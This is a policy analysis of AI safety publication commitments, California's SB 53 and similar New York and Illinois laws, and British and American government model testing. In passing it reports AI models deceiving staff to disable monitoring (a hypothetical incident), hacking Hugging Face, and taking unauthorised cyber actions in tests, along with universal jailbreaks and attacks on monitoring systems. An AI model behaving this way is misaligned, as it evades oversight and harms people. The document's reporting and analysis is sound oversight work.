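If company B publishes, company A gains 2 by staying silent and only 1 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by also staying silent and loses 1 by publishing. The same is true for B, so each company is always better off by 1 if it doesn't publish. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had published. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of more than 1 for staying silent would make publishing the better choice for each company.

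Real companies face the choice again with every new model, so each could agree to keep publishing as long as its rivals do. But they would need to agree on what counts as a failure to publish, and Google's "experimental" release shows how easily they could disagree.

A stronger objection is that the example leaves out benefits that only the publishing company receives. A good report can improve the company's reputation, reassure business customers and help recruit researchers who care about safety. It may also persuade politicians that they need not legislate yet. If these private benefits are worth more than 1, the company will publish whatever its rivals do.

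The record shows that publishing has real private benefits. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when no rival had one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before they signed the commitments at Seoul. Well-known companies also did better than the rest. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The members faced more public attention, but they also had more staff to write the documents and an industry body to advise them.

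But private benefits seem to be enough to motivate some kinds of publication and not others. A framework is a single document that a company can publish when it suits, and the Paris summit drew attention to companies that had not produced one. A prompt report on a new model may delay the launch, and it may contain bad news. The leading companies most often fell short on these reports, as we would expect from the example.

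The hope of delaying regulation also became a weaker motive for companies to keep their promises in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January. In Britain, Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but TIME reported that by February 2025 the new government had delayed its plans to regulate. In the following months, some companies published their reports late or not at all. The timing fits a weaker motive, but growing competition between developers could have caused the same lapses on its own.

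### What the promises achieved

The promises helped safety frameworks spread. In September 2023 only one company had published such a policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, explains that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

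Several of the new frameworks appeared in the week before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published. The deadline probably also led some companies to publish that would not otherwise have done so. The model reports had no deadline, and there was no similar rush to publish them.

The promises also gave lawmakers something to copy. The White House had described its commitments as a first step towards binding rules. METR has compared the company frameworks with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which use the same basic structure. SB 53, for example, requires a framework to cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, as the companies' own frameworks do. Legislators could argue that they were asking for little more than the leading companies had already agreed to do.

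Critics can do more about a missing document now that some commitments to publish have legal force. In 2025 the parliamentarians could only ask Google to keep its promise. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the complaint as a possible breach of state law.

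## State laws that require publication in California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to make the companies' promises legally binding and set deadlines for them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to users, whatever it calls the release. Google had excused its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling that release "experimental".

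Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state Senate had approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the changes replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

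Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later. Of the three laws, only California's is in force in December 2026.

### Who has to comply in California

SB 53 applies to every "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so some duties begin before a model is finished. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company counts only if it uses, or intends to use, the required computing power itself. The law probably doesn't cover a business that makes small changes to somebody else's model.

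Most of the safety duties fall on large frontier developers. California's $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates, such as a parent company, in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor way to identify the "smaller companies behind the frontier" that the legislature wanted to spare, because a company funded by investors and with no sales could train the world's most capable model and still count as small.

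The law covers only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

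The definition leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot is still covered. The legal definition may therefore be stricter than the frameworks of companies that count only the danger their model adds to what is already available.

### What a company must publish

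A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
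- using outside assessors
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model files from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that the company follows these procedures
- managing the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The law requires companies to describe each approach but does not require any particular approach. A company could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

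The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and it could work under the new version for nearly a month before the public sees it. Anthropic sets a stricter deadline in its voluntary policy, where it promises to share each new version by the date it takes effect.

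Every frontier developer's transparency report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The summaries need not include details such as the number of trials or the version of the model tested, although readers need both to judge the results.

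The duty to report applies when a company "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy it. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A private release can count, however, and Anthropic's release of Mythos to partner organisations appears to be an example.

A company must also report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The law lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Developers update their products frequently, so the developer's standard may determine how often the public gets new test results.

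Companies can remove material from any of these documents if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Companies decide for themselves what to remove, and SB 53 does not require them to show the full version to an official.

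### What a company must tell the state

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. In an emergency, the developer must tell whichever authority is best placed to act, such as the police, within 24 hours.

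OES or the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public will get only anonymised totals, in annual reports from 1 January 2027.

### False statements, broken promises and fines

SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from giving a false or misleading account of their models' catastrophic risks, or of how they manage those risks, if the error is material. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

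A large developer must also "comply with" its framework, and this duty has no exception for good faith. A company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a safeguard may have a defence against the charge of misleading the public, but it has still violated the framework.

Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The law does not specify whether a report that is ten days late counts as one violation or ten. Its fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its short report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. California might still be able to sue the company under the state's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice.

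### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish these employees, or use a contract to stop them, for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

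An employee who sues must show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees. They must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must show the reports to directors and senior officers, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it.

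These whistleblower rules could matter more than the fines, because employees are often the only people who can see that a company has ignored its framework. But the rules cover only a narrow group, so an engineer who works on ordinary products and discovers a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What New York and Illinois changed

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on it, keeping its definitions, ten framework subjects, transparency report and redaction rules. The table shows the main differences, based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

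| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
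| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company therefore can't delay its report until it has finished investigating.

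To register in New York, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register, and will publish the names of the companies that have registered. New York also requires a framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", a phrase that is not in California's law.

New York's most important addition is probably the new office's power to write regulations to carry out the law. The office can also consider requiring companies to report or publish more. In California, OES can make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards count as equivalent to the state's.

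Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily. The start date for the state's transparency reports is less clear. The law firm McDermott gives it as 1 January 2028 in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but the clause on these reports has no date of its own, which suggests that it applies when the law takes effect in 2027. The difference will matter little to companies that already publish the same report for California.

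### The same release by two companies

Suppose two companies each release a model on 1 March 2027 and offer it in all three states. Each model was trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The first company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and the second had $400 million. Neither company has affiliates.

On 1 May, each company loosens its policy on cyberattacks. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June, each learns that its model deceived staff in order to switch off its monitoring. The deception happened outside any test and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which makes it a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

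| Event | Company with $2 billion | Company with $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| By release day | Framework on its website; full transparency report; registration in New York and Illinois | Short transparency report with no safety results |
| Every three months | Summary of the risks of internal deployment, sent to all three states | Nothing |
| Policy change on 1 May | New framework and a justification by 31 May | Nothing |
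| Incident on 7 June | Reports to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 10 June, and to California by 22 June | The same reports |
| Maximum fines for not reporting the incident | $3 million in total for a first violation in each state | None under these laws |

If the incident put lives in immediate danger, both companies would also have to warn a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 8 June.

The larger company would earn $3 million in about 13 hours. A fine of that size would not deter it from hiding an incident that might drive away a major customer. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law would probably be a stronger deterrent.

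The smaller company's users would learn which languages the model supports, but not whether it can help someone make a weapon. The company still could not legally lie about that risk. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028. A fast-growing company could therefore operate above that threshold for up to a year before the fuller rules applied.

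### What companies published in the first year

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, while xAI published only a brief framework. The leading developers could keep using system cards for their transparency reports.

The public still can't see how the confidential parts of the law are working. Three annual reports are due from January 2027: OES's incident totals, the attorney general's similar summary of whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology's advice on whether to change the law's definitions. Low incident totals would be hard to interpret, since they could mean that few serious incidents happened or that companies did not report them.

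OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

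OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and had explained its reading of the framework in the model's system card.

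The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an older and less capable OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that he did not find the framework ambiguous. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

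OpenAI's explanation is weakest on timing. A company that finds its own rule unclear can change it and publish a justification before the release, but OpenAI gave its interpretation in the system card for the model that had triggered the rule. If a court accepted that approach, a developer could avoid an inconvenient commitment by reinterpreting it on release day.

The case would still have been hard to win. If OpenAI was already using its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 in February, it could argue that it had broken at most a voluntary policy. The state would then have to show that the company had misled the public about its safeguards, and OpenAI could reply that it had acted in good faith.

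The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under SB 53 by early December 2026. The Midas Project's September complaint about the Astra models gives the state another chance to decide how strictly companies must follow what they publish.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's strongest action over the Hugging Face attack came in late September 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed California's laws.

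California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

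OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The older laws offer him more than SB 53 does, because the only penalty under SB 53 for a bad framework or a broken promise is a capped fine. SB 53 could still matter in the case, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

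Published safety claims can therefore also expose a company to legal risk under laws other than SB 53, which gives it more reason to keep them vague.

### Whether an empty document is enough

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little of companies, which need only adopt a safety plan of their choice, describe it honestly and follow it. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law sets no standard format or test of quality.

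The framework must cover all ten subjects, and the attorney general can sue over a document that is not "compliant", so an empty document would break the law. It is less clear whether a framework with one bland paragraph on each subject would comply. A court would have to decide how much a company must say to "describe" its approach, with little in the law to guide it.

Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the choices California must make in implementing the law. But California has no body with clear power to set a binding standard for frameworks, while New York has a new office that does. If that office defines what "in detail" means, companies will probably add the extra material to the one framework they publish for everybody, so California will benefit too.

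### The lack of a minimum safety standard

A more basic objection is that SB 53 allows a company to publish a reckless policy and follow it. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not require a company to withhold a dangerous model.

Supporters accept this. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" in American regulation, and that its purpose is to produce evidence for better laws later. In its findings, the legislature says that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that follows a reckless framework can still be sued for the harm it causes. Bonta's case is an early test of this kind of lawsuit. However, it began only after the attack, and courts are slow to establish what care the law requires.

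### Three laws instead of one

Lawyers describe the combined effect of the three laws differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call it an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging for the states.

One set of documents will mostly satisfy the publication rules in all three states, so the second description fits those rules better. A company can meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours. It could avoid some duplication if the federal government set an equivalent standard for incident reports, because all three laws allow for that. Illinois would accept the federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

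The extra costs come from registration, fees and the Illinois audit. Few companies qualify as large frontier developers, so each may have to pay a noticeable share of the cost of running New York's office, but this is a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so few large developers could avoid the rules by staying out of those states.

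### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states some room to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Courts usually examine other compelled speech much more strictly.

Two rulings from 2024 suggest that California's publication requirements could be vulnerable in court. The federal appeals court that covers the state blocked part of a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. Weeks earlier, it had ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful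 material.

SB 53 also requires companies to write about the harm their models could do. Unlike a release date, an assessment of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon involves judgement, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to criticise its own product.

California can reasonably answer that whether a model passed a stated test is closer to fact than whether a post is hateful, and that few people dispute that mass-casualty attacks are bad. SB 53 also lets each company choose its own thresholds and requires summaries of assessments made under the company's own framework. The state would probably find the requirement to publish basic facts easiest to defend and the requirement to publish risk summaries hardest. Dictating what frameworks say in order to fix thin ones would make the law more vulnerable to challenge.

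xAI has already challenged a different California disclosure law in federal court. Its suit of December 2025 concerned a rule that makes developers describe their training data, which the company called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact such secrets. But that protection does not answer the objection to compelled speech, because a company still has to publish the rest.

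## What regulators learn from published documents and from private access

California's officials can read what AI companies publish, and they also receive confidential filings, but they have no right to test a model. The national testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, are often allowed to test models, sometimes before release, but they cannot make a company hand over documents. No regulator in either country has a standing right to all three kinds of evidence: published documents, confidential filings and model tests.

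### Seven questions a regulator would ask

The table compares what a regulator could learn from the filings that state laws require and from the tests that companies currently allow.

| Question | What a public document shows | What a confidential filing adds | What direct testing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities does the model have? | The company's own results, without the most sensitive details | Little, except about models in internal use | Independent results, including from classified tests |
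| Do the safeguards work? | A description, and a summary of attempts to defeat them | Nothing routine | Weaknesses the company missed, and whether its repairs work |
| Did the company follow its own policy? | The policy, and the company's account of following it | Occasional clues from incident reports | Very little |
| Which models is it using internally? | Its general approach to managing them | Regular summaries of the risks | Evidence about any models it hands over |
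| Has anything gone wrong? | Incidents it chooses to describe | A short report on each serious incident | Some faults before they cause harm |
| How does the model compare with its rivals? | Scores from tests that differ between companies | Nothing | Results from the same tests on every model |
| Could somebody steal the model? | A general description of security | Nothing routine | Almost nothing |

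Companies publish a good deal about their models' dangerous abilities, but they choose the tests and leave out details that would help an attacker. Government testers can also use the government's own secrets. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, Gold quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that some risks are hard for anyone but a government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

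**Safeguards.** Direct testing adds the most for safeguards, because a description of a filter is a poor guide to whether a skilled attacker can get past it. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what the two governments' testers had found by September 2025. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI tool that carries out tasks for its user. In certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI and CAISI also tested the filters on Anthropic's Claude models and found "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic then changed the filters' design.

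**Following the policy.** In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a government test might have shown whether the model could work alone for long periods, but not what OpenAI's managers believed when they approved the release. A regulator needs internal records or a whistleblower to learn what managers believed, which is why California's attorney general relied on subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack.

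For models used internally, the company writes the summaries that California receives, and testers see only the models it gives them. Testers can still learn something about how a company supervises its own models. In July 2026, AISI described how its staff attack developers' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

Tests cannot reveal past incidents at a company, and they can cause new ones. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had not escaped, and CyberScoop reported that AISI was running the test with internet access and without the companies' usual filters.

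A government can compare rival developers' models by giving them all the same tasks. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which no single developer's system card could have shown.

None of the three sources reveals much about how well a company protects its models from theft. Companies have good reason to describe their security only broadly, and a tester who can use a model still cannot see the network that stores it. To learn more, a regulator would have to inspect the company or hire people to try to breach its security.

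### How AISI gets access and what it publishes

The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. Google DeepMind's research partnership with the institute covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards.

A company that cooperates fully gives AISI much more access than a customer gets. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions, and AISI attacked the biological safeguards over several rounds. The timing of access varies. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release but received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

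AISI has become more open about its results. In February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would not publish its methods or detailed results because this might let somebody manipulate the tests. AISI now publishes evaluations of named models, but ministers will not say which models it has received. In a January 2026 written answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security concerns, and said AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

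The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what a government can safely publish. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the simulated attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate well. The true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

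AISI also publishes results that are unfavourable to companies. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks they could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting a doubling every few months.

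AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though some had become much harder to defeat. For certain kinds of harmful request, one of two models released six months apart took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

The report also has unusually direct evidence on biology. AISI asked people without expertise to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying one out. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities; if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

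These figures help a legislator decide whether AI needs more attention, but they don't help much in judging a particular company. AISI mostly pooled its results, did not set out to compare developers, and withheld the details of its riskiest tasks. Readers could learn that every system had weak points, but they could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest.

### Mythos 5.1 and the October evaluations

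AISI does not always get access to models before their release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, according to a Financial Times story described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. The Financial Times called it the first time a major model had been withheld from AISI before launch, although Google had done much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

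Anthropic did not explain its decision. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to fit in with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

By October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's announcement of 12 October named no models, so it did not show whether Anthropic had changed its mind.

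When the list of tested models is secret, a company can withhold a model without the public hearing about it from the government, and in this case a newspaper reported it.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

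By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing.

The White House soon made this work less visible. According to Gold, it had CAISI delete the May announcement within days because the news would conflict with a planned executive order, and it told the centre to stop communicating with the public. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

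The assessments CAISI has published since then seem to be of Chinese models. They include one of GLM-5.2 and a joint study with AISI that found Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at cyberattacks. Americans can therefore learn more about their own companies' models from the British government than from CAISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Part of the reason may be that CAISI has only about $15 million a year and roughly 30 staff, while AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. But CAISI may report its findings only in confidence, so the system cards are weak evidence of what it found. Its work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it can find serious flaws.

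### The executive order of June 2026

The order that Trump signed on 2 June created a review that deals only with hacking. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
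2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end at the release to partners, not the public release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The order does not set up tests for biological weapons or loss of control, or require anyone to publish results.

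Trump's AI cybersecurity order rules out a compulsory licence, but companies may still feel obliged to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to be expected to comply with the review periods and the trusted-partner system. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said within days that it would take part.

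The public has learned very little about the review since. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, officials met their 1 August deadline for designing it, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. People at the companies told CNN that month that they were unsure which models it covered. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

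The administration has since put more weight on companies checking themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

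In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology for general use, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. In response, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Older models stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

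The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters for chips bound for China, but had never used them so broadly.

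Most of what the public knew came from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards on certain cyber tasks, including finding software flaws. It described the problem as narrow and common to other models, and said it had not received detailed written evidence. Axios reported that Amazon, which develops its own models, had raised concerns with the Treasury Secretary about Anthropic's safety.

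CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for acting this way. If the weakness was serious, each extra day gave attackers more time to use it, and publishing the evidence might have helped them do so. The administration also had no licensing system or safety regulator. One senior official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

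The case against is stronger for the period after the first few days. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the government had stopped a real danger or overreacted to a small one. They also couldn't rule out a political motive, because the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Other developers could not learn what they had to do to avoid the same treatment.

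Just Security suggested that the department explain the type of threat, what Anthropic had to fix, and whether other models might face similar restrictions. Officials could have done this without describing the method of attack. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

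### Private testing or publication

People who favour private testing argue that it lets testers examine a model while there is still time to fix it, and work with details that would be dangerous to publish. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can also use national security information in their tests. Defenders of the American approach add that the technology changes too fast for fixed public rules.

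Others worry about who checks the government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access to AI are moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

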